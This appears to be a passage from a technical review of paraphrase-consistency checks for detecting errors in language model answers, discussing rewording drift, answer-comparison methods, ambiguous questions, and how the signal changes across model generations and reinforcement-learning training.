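| GPT-4o | 2.9% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| *Rewordings per question* | *8.4* | *4.4* | *7.3* |

The researchers conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the filter is. That seems right for the weaker models, whose rates hardly moved. But with GPT-5 as the second judge, GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell by about half and GPT-4.1's by about a third. Drift may add roughly one percentage point to every model's rate, which is a much larger share of a 3% rate than of a 13% rate. One point is only about ten questions here, so these comparisons are rough.

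The last row shows that GPT-5 rejected about 14% of the rewordings that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted, while GPT-5.4-mini rejected nearly half. Since people disagreed with the original pipeline on only 7.6% of pairs, GPT-5.4-mini must have rejected many rewordings that people would have accepted.

### Whether drift spoils the signal

The best-known evidence that a check can work despite bad rewordings comes from Khan and Fu. Their score stayed useful even though many of their generated questions were not true paraphrases. Given a surfing picture and the answer "1", their generator wrote "how many people are in the water?" but also "what is the background?".

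This probably doesn't carry over to ordinary paraphrasing. Their generator worked back from the model's answer without access to the original question. Given the answer "unicorns", it produced a question about what animals were painted on the surfboard. If the picture has no unicorns, a model will probably answer that question differently, which counts against the original answer. The check tests whether the answer fits the picture, so the new question can be quite unlike the original. A text-only paraphrase check has no picture to compare the answer with.

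Sadanandan and Behzadan tested the effect of drift on their chest X-ray questions by removing every rewording that changed the type of question or reversed it with a negation, about 20% of the 4,251 rewordings. The number of questions with a changed answer fell only from 114 to 104, and the AUROC of entropy for predicting those changes barely rose, from 82.3% to 82.6%.

Drift causes false alarms only when the model changes its answer in response. This model mostly kept its answer when "Is X present?" became "Can you rule out X?", perhaps because the researchers had trained it to give consistent answers. A model more sensitive to the difference might have produced many more false alarms, so the apparent lack of harm from drift may not hold for other models. The experiment also didn't test whether changed answers predict errors, only whether entropy predicts changed answers. And the quality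 of the rewordings is uncertain, since a clinician had individually reviewed a rewording for only 28 of the 861 questions.

Dixon's experiment comes closer to separating a change of wording from a change of content. Dixon gave two small OpenAI models evidence about invented scenarios in which the correct probability of each of three outcomes was known exactly. Dixon used the probabilities the models assigned to their permitted answers to estimate the probability of each outcome, then checked whether these estimates stayed within a preset margin when the presentation changed.

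After plain rewording, the estimates stayed within the margin in 93.8% of cases for one model and 100% for the other. These figures fell to 70.8% and 81.3% when the prompt gave the evidence before the definitions of the outcomes, though the information was the same.

The models did respond to what they read. Leaving out evidence made their estimates clearly worse, and contradictory evidence moved the estimates in the correct direction at least 95.8% of the time. With 24 scenarios and two repeats of each, the percentages for rewording and reordering are rough, but the difference between them is large. That difference suggests that a model can react to a faithful change, and that the number of flags depends on whether the tester counts reordering as rewording. Faghih and colleagues include reordering among their tips.

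Without a check on the rewordings, nobody can tell how much of the instability comes from the model and how much from changes in the question's meaning. Ganesh and colleagues didn't check their automatic paraphrases, which weakens their Wiki-FACTOR results.

### Close rewordings and distant ones

A rewording close to the original is unlikely to change the question's meaning, but it may be a weak test. In an earlier system, Raj and colleagues used three models to write rewordings and filtered the results in two steps. They found the remaining rewordings too similar to each other, so they introduced the four rules to get more variety. A rewording with new vocabulary and structure is a harder test, but it also has more places where the meaning can change.

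Strict filters favor paraphrases that stay close to the original question. Faghih and colleagues therefore describe the instability they measured as a conservative lower bound, because real users phrase questions in more varied ways. It is a lower bound only if the filters removed more genuine instability than the remaining changes in meaning added. It isn't obvious that they did for GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K, where a second judge cut the mismatch rate by half.

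Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that when a model rewords questions for itself, its abilities limit how varied the rewordings can be, and they suggest collecting questions from real users instead. The model may also write its own misreading of a question into the rewordings. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, Nell gives some of her cards to Jeff, and the question is how many more cards of one kind than of another she has left. If a model thinks the question is how many cards Jeff received, its rewordings may all ask about Jeff's cards, and it may then judge them equivalent to the original, in which case its wrong answer will look stable.

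A different model might interpret the question correctly and expose the error, but it can also introduce new misreadings. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini both to write the rewordings and to judge them, so a misreading in the first step could go undetected in the second, although the separate entailment model gives some protection.

A person can often tell whether a reworded question still asks the same thing by reading the rewording that caused the flag. They can see that a question about Nell has become a question about Jeff without knowing the answer to either one.

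### Judging whether two answers agree

Faithful rewordings still cause false alarms if the comparison counts answers with the same meaning as different. Raj and colleagues give the example of "I love cats" and "felines are my favorite", which share no words. Dixon describes a model that can recommend either "urgent review" or "immediate escalation" for a patient. One wording of the prompt gives these phrases probabilities of 45% and 15%, and another gives 20% and 40%. The most likely phrase changes, but the probability of an urgent response is 60% both times.

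Raj and colleagues had three volunteers label pairs of answers to 100 TruthfulQA questions as consistent or not, to find out which ways of comparing answers match human judgement. The volunteers agreed closely. The table compares five automatic measures on text-davinci-003's answers to reworded questions. The middle column gives each measure's average score over the whole question set.

| Way of comparing answers | Average score | Correlation with people |
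|---|---|---|
| Shared names | 30.6% | 0.14 |
| Shared words | 15.6% | 0.26 |
| Paraphrase detector | 53.9% | 0.55 |
| Entailment | 35.5% | 0.73 |
| Entropy, after a model groups the answers | 1.4 bits | 0.83 |

The same model looks 16% consistent by one measure and 54% by another, so a threshold on such a score applies only to the way of comparing answers it was set for. Counting shared words or names was close to useless here, and even the best measure didn't match people's judgments perfectly.

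Raj and colleagues also report that consistency and accuracy were unrelated. Their figures are less clear, since one of their two accuracy measures correlated at 0.44 with the entropy score and the other at 0.11. Both measures compare the answer's text with a reference answer, so they have the same problem.

A second experiment supports their point better. They showed the model its own earlier answers and had it choose the most correct one. The paraphrase detector's score for text-davinci-003 rose from 53.9% to 88.9%, while one accuracy measure rose by 1.6 points and the other fell by 1.1.

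Mistakes in comparing answers add up across rewordings, just as drift does. If each comparison has a 3% chance of a false mismatch, ten comparisons will produce at least one for 26% of stable answers. With 5% drift per rewording as well, the share with at least one mismatch rises to 56%. The opposite mistake, treating different answers as the same, lowers flag recall by hiding errors.

Multiple-choice questions largely avoid the problem. Zhao and colleagues grouped multiple-choice answers with 100% precision, compared with 81% to 90% for free-text answers to factual questions. Ganesh and colleagues used only multiple choice, partly because a model judge would have added its own validity and reliability problems. Faghih and colleagues allowed free text, but for factual questions they accepted a grade only if at least three of four model judges agreed.

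A user without a reference answer has to compare the answers with each other, and repeating the same comparison won't reveal a systematic mistake. Shortening the answers first can help, as when Raj and colleagues had the model reduce each long answer to a few words. Showing the questions to the model that compares the answers, as SAC3 does, can also prevent a false alarm when a rewording has reversed the question.

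## What ambiguous questions do to the signal

If a question has more than one reading, even a faithful paraphrase can get a different correct answer. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael et al., 2020) gives the example of a Google search, "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" The film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in British and American cinemas on 16 November. Each date is correct under one reading of "come out", so a model that knows both may give one date for some wordings and the other for the rest.

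### One film with two release dates

In an invented example, a model answers the original search query with 16 November, and a tester then asks it the same question in ten other wordings.

| Phrase in the rewording | Rewordings | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "release date" | 4 | 16 November |
| "arrive" | 2 | 16 November |
| "first appear" | 3 | 4 November |
| "debut" | 1 | 4 November |

Six of the ten answers match the original answer, so its stability is 60%. A check with a threshold of 80% would flag the original answer, although every answer is correct under some reading of the question. If the model had never learned the date of the premiere, it would probably have answered 16 November every time and scored 100%.

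A strict filter might reject "first appear" and "debut" for changing the meaning, but even wording that only slightly favors one reading can make the answers disagree. If each rewording has a 10% chance of moving the model to the other reading, at least one of ten will do so 65% of the time. An 80% agreement threshold allows two disagreements in ten, so it would flag only 7% of such questions. If the chance is 40%, as in the table, it would flag 83% of them.

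### Unclear questions and missing knowledge

A question is ambiguous when its words support more than one reading. Min and colleagues found a search asking how many sacks Clay Matthews had in his career, but two American football players have that name, one with 69.5 sacks and the other with 91.5. A question is underspecified when its meaning is plain but it leaves out a detail the answer depends on, such as a date, a place or a unit. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) gives the example "Who was the president in 1989?", which leaves out the country. The distinction isn't sharp, and Min and colleagues count missing dates as a type of ambiguity.

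Lacking the answer to a clear question is a different problem from ambiguity. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Don't You Know?* that the distinction matters because it changes what a system should do. If the model lacks knowledge, the system should look the answer up or decline to give one, but if the question is unclear, it should ask the user what they mean.

Answers can also vary when a clear question has several acceptable answers. For "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", either faction is a complete answer. Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from the question or the world, and epistemic when it comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. A stability score combines both kinds in one number.

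### How common ambiguous questions are

Min and colleagues took 14,042 questions from NQ-open, a set of real Google searches, and paid people to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer. For the test questions, two people searched independently and a third reviewed their work. Only 44% of the test questions had a single answer, while 24% had two, 16% had three and 16% had four or more.

In a sample of 100 questions, the most common source of ambiguity was which event the question referred to (39%). One search asked for the season in which two *Grey's Anatomy* characters get married. They marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7. Unclear properties came next (27%), such as whether an episode count includes a bonus episode. Many of the ambiguities became apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages, so the person asking and anyone checking a rewording would probably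 miss them.

The exact share of ambiguous questions depends on how hard people look. It was 47% for the training questions, where only one person searched, and the test set contains more difficult questions than usual. *ASQA* (2022), which builds on the same data, reports between 2 and 46 readings for each ambiguous question.

Other question sets have the problem to different degrees. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) used an automatic classifier to find underspecified questions in four popular sets. The share ranged from 15.9% in TriviaQA, which trivia enthusiasts wrote, to 53.4% in FRAMES.

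NQ-open is also one of the two datasets behind the more realistic evidence for SAC3. Some of the correct answers that SAC3 scored as suspicious may therefore have been to ambiguous questions, which GPT-3.5 interpreted differently after they were reworded. Such cases would have lowered SAC3's AUROC, which was 77.2%, even though the model's knowledge was correct.

### Whether the answers show why they vary

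In 2023, Cole and colleagues tested ways of deciding when a model should decline to answer, using questions many of which were ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) summarizes their results. On ambiguous questions, confidence scores based on repeated answers were better calibrated than the model's likelihoods. But when Cole and colleagues tried to predict from the model's outputs whether a question was ambiguous, no method did meaningfully better than chance. Repeated answers can therefore be a relatively good guide to when a model should decline, even if they don't show why the answers differ.

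Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that no score computed only from the distribution of a model's answers can reliably separate ambiguity from ignorance. They write p for the model's distribution over answers and p* for the true one, which can include several right answers. They measure ignorance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p*‖p) = Σ p* ln(p*/p)

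which is zero when the two distributions match. In the film example, suppose the model gives 16 November 60% of the time and 4 November 40% of the time. If both dates are right in those proportions, its ignorance is zero. If the question had asked only about the premiere, just 4 November would be right and its ignorance would be −ln 0.4, or 0.92. The model's answers are the same in both cases, so any score computed from them must be the same too.

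The problem largely disappears when a question has exactly one right answer. If a model's answers to such a question vary widely, none of them has a high probability, including the right one. This helps explain why agreement-based checks do well on sets of clear questions.

Tomov and colleagues then tested six models from three families on TriviaQA, which they treated as having one right answer per question, and on two sets of questions with several right answers each. They measured how often each method ranked a question where the model's ignorance was greater above one where it was smaller. Random ranking would score 50%, as with AUROC.

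| Method | One right answer | Several (AmbigQA*) | Several (MAQA*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of repeated answers | 73–91% | 57–67% | 52–59% |
| Disagreement among three models | 85–87% | 58–60% | 50–51% |
| Trained probe of the model's internal state | 69–80% | 61–62% | 56–64% |

The drop is large, but it probably overstates the problem for someone who would accept any right answer. To estimate p*, the researchers counted how often each fact appeared in Wikipedia. For a question asking for one princess in *Frozen*, there were 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, so the true distribution is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. A model that always says Elsa is right every time, but it counts as ignorant because its answers are far from that distribution. The experiment also uses questions that have several right answers however clearly they are phrased, so it doesn't directly measure how often a reworded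 search produces a false alarm.

*MAQA* (2024) found that uncertainty measures lost much less of their ability to detect errors on ambiguous questions from AmbigQA than on questions that ask for several answers. The paper's explanation is that most ambiguous questions still seem to call for a single answer. If a model picks one reading, its answers won't vary much. Staliūnaitė and colleagues similarly found that, for Llama 3.1-8B, the entropy of ten repeated answers identified ambiguous AmbigQA questions with an AUROC of only 54%. Ambiguity therefore can't have been the main reason those answers varied.

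These experiments resampled the same wording. Rewording could have a larger effect, because new words can favour a different reading.

### Writing out the readings

If the answers alone can't show why they vary, a tester can remove the ambiguity from the question. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this in three steps.

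1. A language model writes clarifications of the question, each of which settles on one reading.
2. The model under test answers each clarified question several times.
3. The tester compares the variation between readings with the variation within each reading.

With X as the question, Y as the answer and C as the clarification, the formula is

H(Y|X) = I(Y; C|X) + average over C of H(Y|X, C)

The left side is the entropy of all the answers together. On the right, the mutual information I measures how much the answer depends on the clarification, which estimates the uncertainty due to ambiguity. The last term is the entropy that remains once the interpretation of the question is fixed. If the clarifications remove all the ambiguity, this remaining entropy should come from the model's lack of knowledge.

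For the film, suppose one clarification says "at the London premiere" and the other says "in cinemas", with equal weight.

| Model | Premiere | Cinemas | Total | Between readings | Within a reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows both dates | Always 4 November | Always 16 November | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Guesses between them | Half 4, half 16 | Half 4, half 16 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The two models have the same total entropy, so an ordinary check would treat them alike. Adding the clarifications separates them completely.

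Hou and colleagues tested how well the variation between readings identified ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, using 200 questions and answers from GPT-3.5.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy of answers to the original question | 54.9% |
| Asking the model about the question's ambiguity | 55.0% |
| Between readings, written by a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 67.1% |
| Between readings, written by GPT-4 | 71.7% |
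| Between readings, written by people | 89.8% |

Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025) report in *Ambiguity detection and uncertainty calibration for question answering with large language models* that earlier prompt-based methods mostly did no better than random guessing, which agrees with the result for asking the model. The 89.8% is best read as an upper limit, because people wrote alternative readings only for questions they had already found to be ambiguous, so the clarifications themselves partly reveal whether a question is ambiguous.

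The gap between 71.7% and 89.8% suggests that the hard part is finding the readings. If the clarifying model misses one, variation caused by ambiguity ends up in the last term and looks like ignorance. The clarifying model can also add distinctions that aren't there. With GPT-4's clarifications, variation between readings averaged 0.67 for ambiguous questions but still 0.28 for clear ones.

Hou and colleagues also ran a test close to an ordinary paraphrase check. They had the model rephrase each question instead of clarifying it, then used the total entropy to find wrong answers. On 200 questions from Natural Questions, the source of NQ-open, the AUROC was 72.3% with rephrasing and 63.8% without it. On the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, it was 89.7% with rephrasing and 88.2% without it.

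The entropies from this test give some indirect support for the idea that rewording a question can shift a model from one reading of it to another. On Natural Questions, rephrasing doubled the average entropy for questions the model got right, from 0.29 to 0.58. On GSM8K, where most problems have one clear reading, that average rose only from 0.32 to 0.42. Ambiguity would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between factual questions and arithmetic problems. Entropy also doubled for wrong answers on Natural Questions, which is how rephrasing could improve error detection despite making right answers less stable.

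### Correcting the score for ambiguity

Staliūnaitė and colleagues use an approach that needs less computation. They train one small network to estimate how likely a question is to be ambiguous, then use that estimate to adjust a second network's prediction of whether the answer is wrong. In one version, separate networks handle ambiguous and clear questions, and the ambiguity estimate determines how much each contributes to the prediction.

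The question of how many levels Pac-Man has illustrates the approach. The game has 256 levels, but the difficulty stops increasing after level 21, so both numbers are valid answers. A predictor based only on the spread of answers estimated a 73.8% chance of error, while the corrected version estimated a chance close to zero.

A score's prediction–rejection ratio is 0 if the score does no better than rejecting answers at random and 1 if it rejects every wrong answer before any right one. For Qwen3-14B, correcting the entropy score for ambiguity raised this ratio from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA. The correction raised it much less when the predictor already combined six uncertainty measures, from 0.56 to 0.57 on AmbigQA and from 0.79 to 0.81 on TriviaQA.

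Recognising ambiguity probably doesn't account for all of this improvement. When the researchers replaced the estimates with the dataset's own ambiguity labels, the entropy score improved less, to 0.47 on AmbigQA and 0.67 on TriviaQA. They suggest that a probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label, but the estimate may also contain information about whether the answer is wrong. The network gave the Pac-Man question a 53% chance of being ambiguous, not much above the 44% it gave a clear question about the number of lines in a sonnet. The researchers also chose their settings on the same questions they used for the AmbigQA and TriviaQA results, which they acknowledge may make the figures optimistic.

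### When a model settles on one reading

Ambiguity can also hide an error instead of causing a false alarm. If a model always treats "the president" as the American president, every rewording that leaves out the country will get an answer about the American president. Someone asking about Russia would get a stable answer about the wrong president. A paraphrase check can't catch this, because a faithful rewording wouldn't add the missing country.

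Goloburda and colleagues tested for this by writing 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, another has several acceptable answers, and the third is underspecified, meaning it lacks a detail needed to answer it. One underspecified question, for example, asks which Indo-Aryan language people mainly speak "in that region" of India. The table shows the prediction–rejection ratio of three uncertainty measures, averaged over five models. In the last column, which mixes clear and underspecified questions, any definite answer to an underspecified question counts as wrong.

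| Measure | Clear questions | Several valid answers | Clear and underspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over groups of answers | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Average difference between answers | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

The measures got worse in both cases, but for opposite reasons. When several answers were valid, correct answers varied, so they looked wrong. When the question left out a detail, the models tended to answer from the same reading each time, so their answers looked more certain than wrong answers to clear questions.

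The models almost never asked what the user meant. Llama 3.1-8B did so for 19 of the 539 underspecified questions, Qwen2.5-14B for 4, and the other three models, including GPT-4.1, for none. However, the prompt required a one-sentence reply containing only the answer, which discourages a model from asking for clarification. The figures therefore describe models that are required to answer briefly, as they are in many automated paraphrase checks because short answers are easier to compare.

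Models do better when a test makes clarification part of the task. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) reports that most models were over 70% accurate in conversations with ambiguous requests, but asked too few questions as the conversations got longer. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) concludes that models recognize ambiguity but rarely ask about it. This suggests that prompting models to ask could produce more clarifying questions, even without a better detector of ambiguity.

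*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studied AI agents that search for sources and write research reports. Leaving one key detail out of a request made many of the reports cover less of what the user needed, especially when that detail limited the request's scope. Citation precision, a measure of how well the cited sources support the report, didn't change significantly. The reports were still well supported, but they were about something other than what the user had in mind. Checking the sources would miss this failure, as rewording the question does.

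Writing out the possible readings of a question can expose the model's usual assumption. Adding "in Russia" to the question about the president overrides the assumed country, and a different answer shows that the country matters. This works because a clarification changes the question's meaning, which a paraphrase must preserve.

### Whether the flag is a false alarm

One view is that a paraphrase check raises a false alarm when it flags 16 November as the film's release date. The date is correct for what most people would mean by the question, and someone who wanted to know when they could have seen the film has lost a good answer. Many searches are ambiguous, so a system that declined to answer every ambiguous one would be close to useless.

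The other view is that the flag is useful because it warns the user that the answer depends on something the question left open. An answer that is right on one reading can still mislead someone who meant another. For example, a person who asks for Clay Matthews's career sacks and gets 91.5 has no way of knowing if the number belongs to a different Clay Matthews from the one they meant.

The choice between these views can greatly change flag precision. In an invented set of 200 flagged answers, 80 are wrong on every reading, 60 are right answers to clear questions, and 60 are answers to ambiguous questions, each right on one reading. The benchmark lists only one answer per question, and 30 of the 60 answers to ambiguous questions match it.

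| What makes a flag correct | Correct flags | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong on every reading | 80 | 40% |
| The answer differs from the one listed | 110 | 55% |
| The answer is wrong or the question is ambiguous | 140 | 70% |

The check flags the same answers in all three rows. A benchmark with one listed answer per question matches neither view, because it counts half of the flags on ambiguous questions as correct and half as false alarms, depending on which reading the listed answer happens to fit.

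Such a benchmark also makes stable answers look less accurate than they are. If a model gives 4 November for every wording and the benchmark lists only 16 November, the answer counts as a stable error, which overstates how many errors survive rewording.

These mismatches are common enough to matter. *A²Search* (2025) found valid alternative answers for about 19% of 49,938 training questions that originally had only one reference answer. Min and colleagues cite average agreement of only 49.2% among the people who answered the NQ-open test questions, and they attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguity.

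Accepting every valid answer corrects this, but it can make errors impossible to detect. Staliūnaitė and colleagues include a set of yes-or-no questions on which the evidence conflicts, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. Both answers count as right, so all five models scored 100% on these questions, and flagging any of their answers as wrong would be a false alarm. Yet a user who got an unqualified "yes" would not learn that the evidence conflicts.

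Treating the flag as a false alarm makes sense mainly if the system withholds the answer. Hou and colleagues propose instead showing the user a few clarified versions of an ambiguous question and letting them choose. In their tests, answering the clarified versions was more likely to produce the answer a user wanted than answering the original question, and offering more versions helped further. For the film, the user would see two dates, one for the premiere and one for the cinema release, and could pick the right one without knowing either in advance.

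## Whether the signal lasts as models improve

A paraphrase check that works on one model may not work on its successor. Much of the noise comes from right answers that change with the wording. If better models keep their right answers when a question is reworded but their wrong answers still vary, a changed answer will be a clearer sign of error. But training could also make models repeat their answers whether they are right or wrong, which would leave little variation to detect.

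Zhao and colleagues expected resampling and the model's own probabilities to become less useful as developers trained models to be more "aligned", meaning better at following people's instructions and preferences. They presented rewording as a method that would carry over to upgraded models. It isn't obvious why rewording should be exempt, since training that makes a model settle on one answer could do so under every wording.

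### What the basic formula predicts

Whether the signal lasts depends on how s_R and s_W change. These are the chances that a right answer and a wrong answer, respectively, stay the same when the question is paraphrased. The numbers below are invented. The top row is the model from the earlier 1,000-question example, and the other rows are two possible successors.

| Model | Accuracy | s_R | s_W | Stable answers that are right | Flag recall | Flag precision |
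|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier example | 80% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 90.0% | 60% | 60% |
| Successor with variable errors | 95% | 0.97 | 0.40 | 97.9% | 60% | 51% |
| Successor with stable errors | 95% | 0.97 | 0.80 | 95.8% | 20% | 26% |

If the successor's errors are stable, the check is nearly useless. Keeping only the stable answers raises accuracy from 95% to 95.8%. The check misses four of every five errors, and three of every four answers it flags are correct. Its AUROC is 58.5%, compared with 78.5% for the successor with variable errors. A user could easily overlook this, because 96% of the answers are stable and 96% of those are correct.

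If accuracy went from 80% to 95% while s_R and s_W stayed at 0.90 and 0.40, flag precision would drop from 60% to 24%. Keeping it at 60% would require s_R to rise to about 0.98.

s_W can also rise without a single new stable error. Suppose a model makes 40 errors, of which 10 are stable, and its successor corrects 20 of the unstable ones. The 10 stable errors are now half of the remaining 20, so s_W has doubled from 25% to 50% and flag recall has fallen from 75% to 50%.

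### Errors in larger and newer models

Tan and colleagues found roughly this pattern under resampling. They tested five Qwen2.5 models and four Llama 3 models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but as many or slightly more errors that stayed the same in all 15 samples. Rewording would probably have changed some of these repeated errors, so the effect on a paraphrase check may be smaller.

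Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in stability. Of the chat models Ganesh and colleagues tested, Llama2-13B-Chat and the newer Llama3-8B-Instruct both got about 35% of the Med-HALT medical questions right. Reordering the options changed the older model's answer at least once on 60.5% of the questions, but the newer model's on only 31.0%. The newer model therefore gave the same answer every time on the other 69%. Since it got only about 35% right, it must have repeated a wrong answer on at least 34% of the questions, which is more than half of its errors.

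The same calculation for the older model gives between 5% and 39% of the questions, so the newer model almost certainly has more stable errors. Part of the reason may be that the newer model depends less on where an option appears in the list. That is an improvement in itself, but it makes a stability check less useful. On TruthfulQA the two models were much closer, with at least 67% of the older model's errors and at least 72% of the newer one's staying the same throughout.

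The best evidence on ordinary rewording comes from Faghih and colleagues, who compared six sizes of Qwen 3 with and without long reasoning before the answer. Larger models were generally more accurate and more stable, and long reasoning improved both, but many grades still changed with the wording. Each cell below gives a model's accuracy on the original wording, then the share of questions with conflicting grades across wordings, both in percent.

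| Parameters | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.0 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 41.1 | 62.7 / 47.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.1 / 47.2 | 16.9 / 39.2 | 83.1 / 31.7 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 / 43.1 | 35.7 / 47.4 | 90.8 / 23.1 |
| 8 billion | 3.0 / 35.6 | 47.4 / 31.4 | 93.2 / 20.8 |
| 14 billion | 5.0 / 38.5 | 62.6 / 26.0 | 94.6 / 17.2 |
| 32 billion | 4.2 / 35.5 | 65.2 / 25.8 | 94.2 / 16.5 |

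The smallest model looks very stable on SimpleQA only because it got nothing right, and grades don't show when one wrong answer replaces another. On TruthfulQA, conflicts peaked at 4 billion parameters. Across their 13 models, Faghih and colleagues also found that the gap between the share of questions a model got right in the original wording and the share it got right in at least one wording tended to be widest for models of middling ability. Grades can change most often on questions that a model gets right about half the time, so some of the gain in stability comes from the questions getting easier for the model.

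The check depends separately on how stable right answers are and how stable wrong answers are. With GPT-4.1, the most common grade across rewordings overturned a smaller share of right answers than with GPT-3.5 on all four question sets, so the grades of right answers became more stable. It also corrected a smaller share of the other answers on three of the sets, so the grades of wrong answers became more stable there, but it corrected a larger share on SimpleQA. These figures are only a rough guide to s_R and s_W.

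GPT-4.1 was still far from stable, with conflicting grades on 29.7% of SimpleQA questions and 15.1% of GSM8K problems, compared with 39.8% and 31.7% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4.1 got only 6% of the GSM8K problems wrong in their original wording, so it must have answered at least 9 of those 15 percentage points correctly. If a check flagged every problem whose answer changed, at most 40% of the flagged problems could be ones GPT-4.1 had originally got wrong. The same limit for GPT-3.5 is 61%.

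### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the early detectors

Zhang and colleagues ran SAC3, without its second model, on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. They label all the figures in this comparison as accuracy, but the GPT-3.5 figures match the share of false answers caught on the first two sets and the AUROC on the other two, so the table below uses those labels.

| Question set | Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 |
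|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | False answers caught | 93.2% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| US senators | False answers caught | 97.0% | 61.6% | 66.3% |
| HotpotQA | AUROC | 81.3% | 87.2% | 82.8% |
| NQ-open | AUROC | 77.2% | 82.9% | 72.7% |

The drop on the senator questions doesn't show that GPT-4's own errors had become more stable, because the researchers wrote the false answers. GPT-3.5 may have contradicted those answers because it tended to answer no, and GPT-4 may simply have done so less.

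The gains on HotpotQA and NQ-open are more encouraging, because the right answers vary. However, the description of the HotpotQA set mentions only answers written by GPT-3.5. If GPT-4 checked those instead of its own, the higher AUROC would show that a better model is better at checking another model's answers. Either way, rewording still beat resampling with GPT-4, by 7.5 points on HotpotQA and 6.6 on NQ-open, almost exactly the same margins as with GPT-3.5.

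Zhao and colleagues ran self-detection on ChatGPT and GPT-4. PR-AUC was lower for GPT-4 on four of the six question sets, so at first sight its errors seem harder to detect.

| Question set | ChatGPT: chance | ChatGPT: score | GPT-4: chance | GPT-4: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 10.8 | 40.9 | 6.3 | 36.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 22.5 | 40.2 | 9.7 | 42.7 |
| GSM8K | 11.8 | 56.3 | 6.9 | 36.8 |
| SVAMP | 17.9 | 28.2 | 7.1 | 24.8 |
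| FaVIQ | 46.0 | 59.7 | 37.7 | 56.3 |
| ComQA | 27.1 | 42.9 | 23.0 | 59.0 |

Zhao and colleagues warn against comparing these scores across models. GPT-4 made fewer errors on every set, which lowers flag precision, and therefore PR-AUC, even if s_R and s_W stay the same.

Correcting the scores for chance doesn't give a clear answer. If we divide each score by its chance level, GPT-4 does better on all six sets, but a lower chance level allows a larger ratio. If we measure the share of the gap between chance and 100% that each score covers, GPT-4 does better on four sets and worse on ARC and GSM8K. AUROC would have been a fairer basis for comparison because it doesn't depend on the error rate.

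GPT-4 also got only 5% to 7% of the questions wrong on ARC, GSM8K and SVAMP, or about 10 to 14 out of 200, so a few errors could reverse the comparison. ComQA is more informative because GPT-4 made about 50 errors there and the researchers actually reworded the questions. The score on ComQA rose by 16 points even though the chance level fell, which is some evidence that the signal is getting stronger.

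### What training rewards

Developers now train reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a question with a known solution, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the correct answers more likely.

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that the entropy of the first word fragment fell steadily during training and that sampled answers became more alike in meaning and style. *Unlocking Exploration in RLVR* (2025) describes earlier findings of the same effect, called entropy collapse, in which a model quickly concentrates its probability on a few highly rewarded ways of answering.

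A drop in variety would help the check if it happened only among right answers, because it would raise s_R without raising s_W. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) argues that what matters is how entropy is divided between successful and failed attempts, not the total amount. The paper also cites evidence that this kind of training mainly helps models find solutions they could already reach some of the time, which would tend to make right answers more stable.

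*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual reward does nothing to keep wrong answers varied. A wrong answer gets zero reward whether or not it matches the other wrong answers, so a model can learn to repeat one error without penalty. The researchers trained three small open models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions. They sampled 16 answers to each test question and used the entropy over groups of answers to predict which questions the model would get right. The table gives the average AUROC over four question sets.

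| Model | Before training | Usual reward | Usual reward plus agreement reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 74.7% | 76.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8% | 78.2% | 86.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.3% | 74.8% | 80.5% |

Training with the usual reward barely changed the averages, so these results don't suggest that it destroys the signal. But the effect varied between question sets. For Llama, AUROC rose from 70.5% to 80.9% on HotpotQA, which it had trained on, but fell from 73.6% to 69.6% on NQ-open.

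Yu and colleagues added the agreement reward. A right answer's reward is the share of the model's other answers that agree with it, and a wrong answer's reward is the share that disagree. Suppose three of eight answers are wrong. If the three wrong answers match, each disagrees with five of the other seven and gets a reward of 5/7. If the three differ from one another, each gets a reward of 1, so the model is rewarded more when its wrong answers vary.

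Adding this reward lowered average accuracy by at most two points compared with the usual reward alone. Without the usual reward, Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA fell to about 3%, because a model can get most of the added reward by giving a different wrong answer every time.

Yu and colleagues sampled several answers to a single wording, so it is unclear whether errors that vary between samples would also vary between wordings. Still, the experiment shows that a model's capability doesn't determine s_W. Developers can influence it, though those who care only about accuracy have no reason to.

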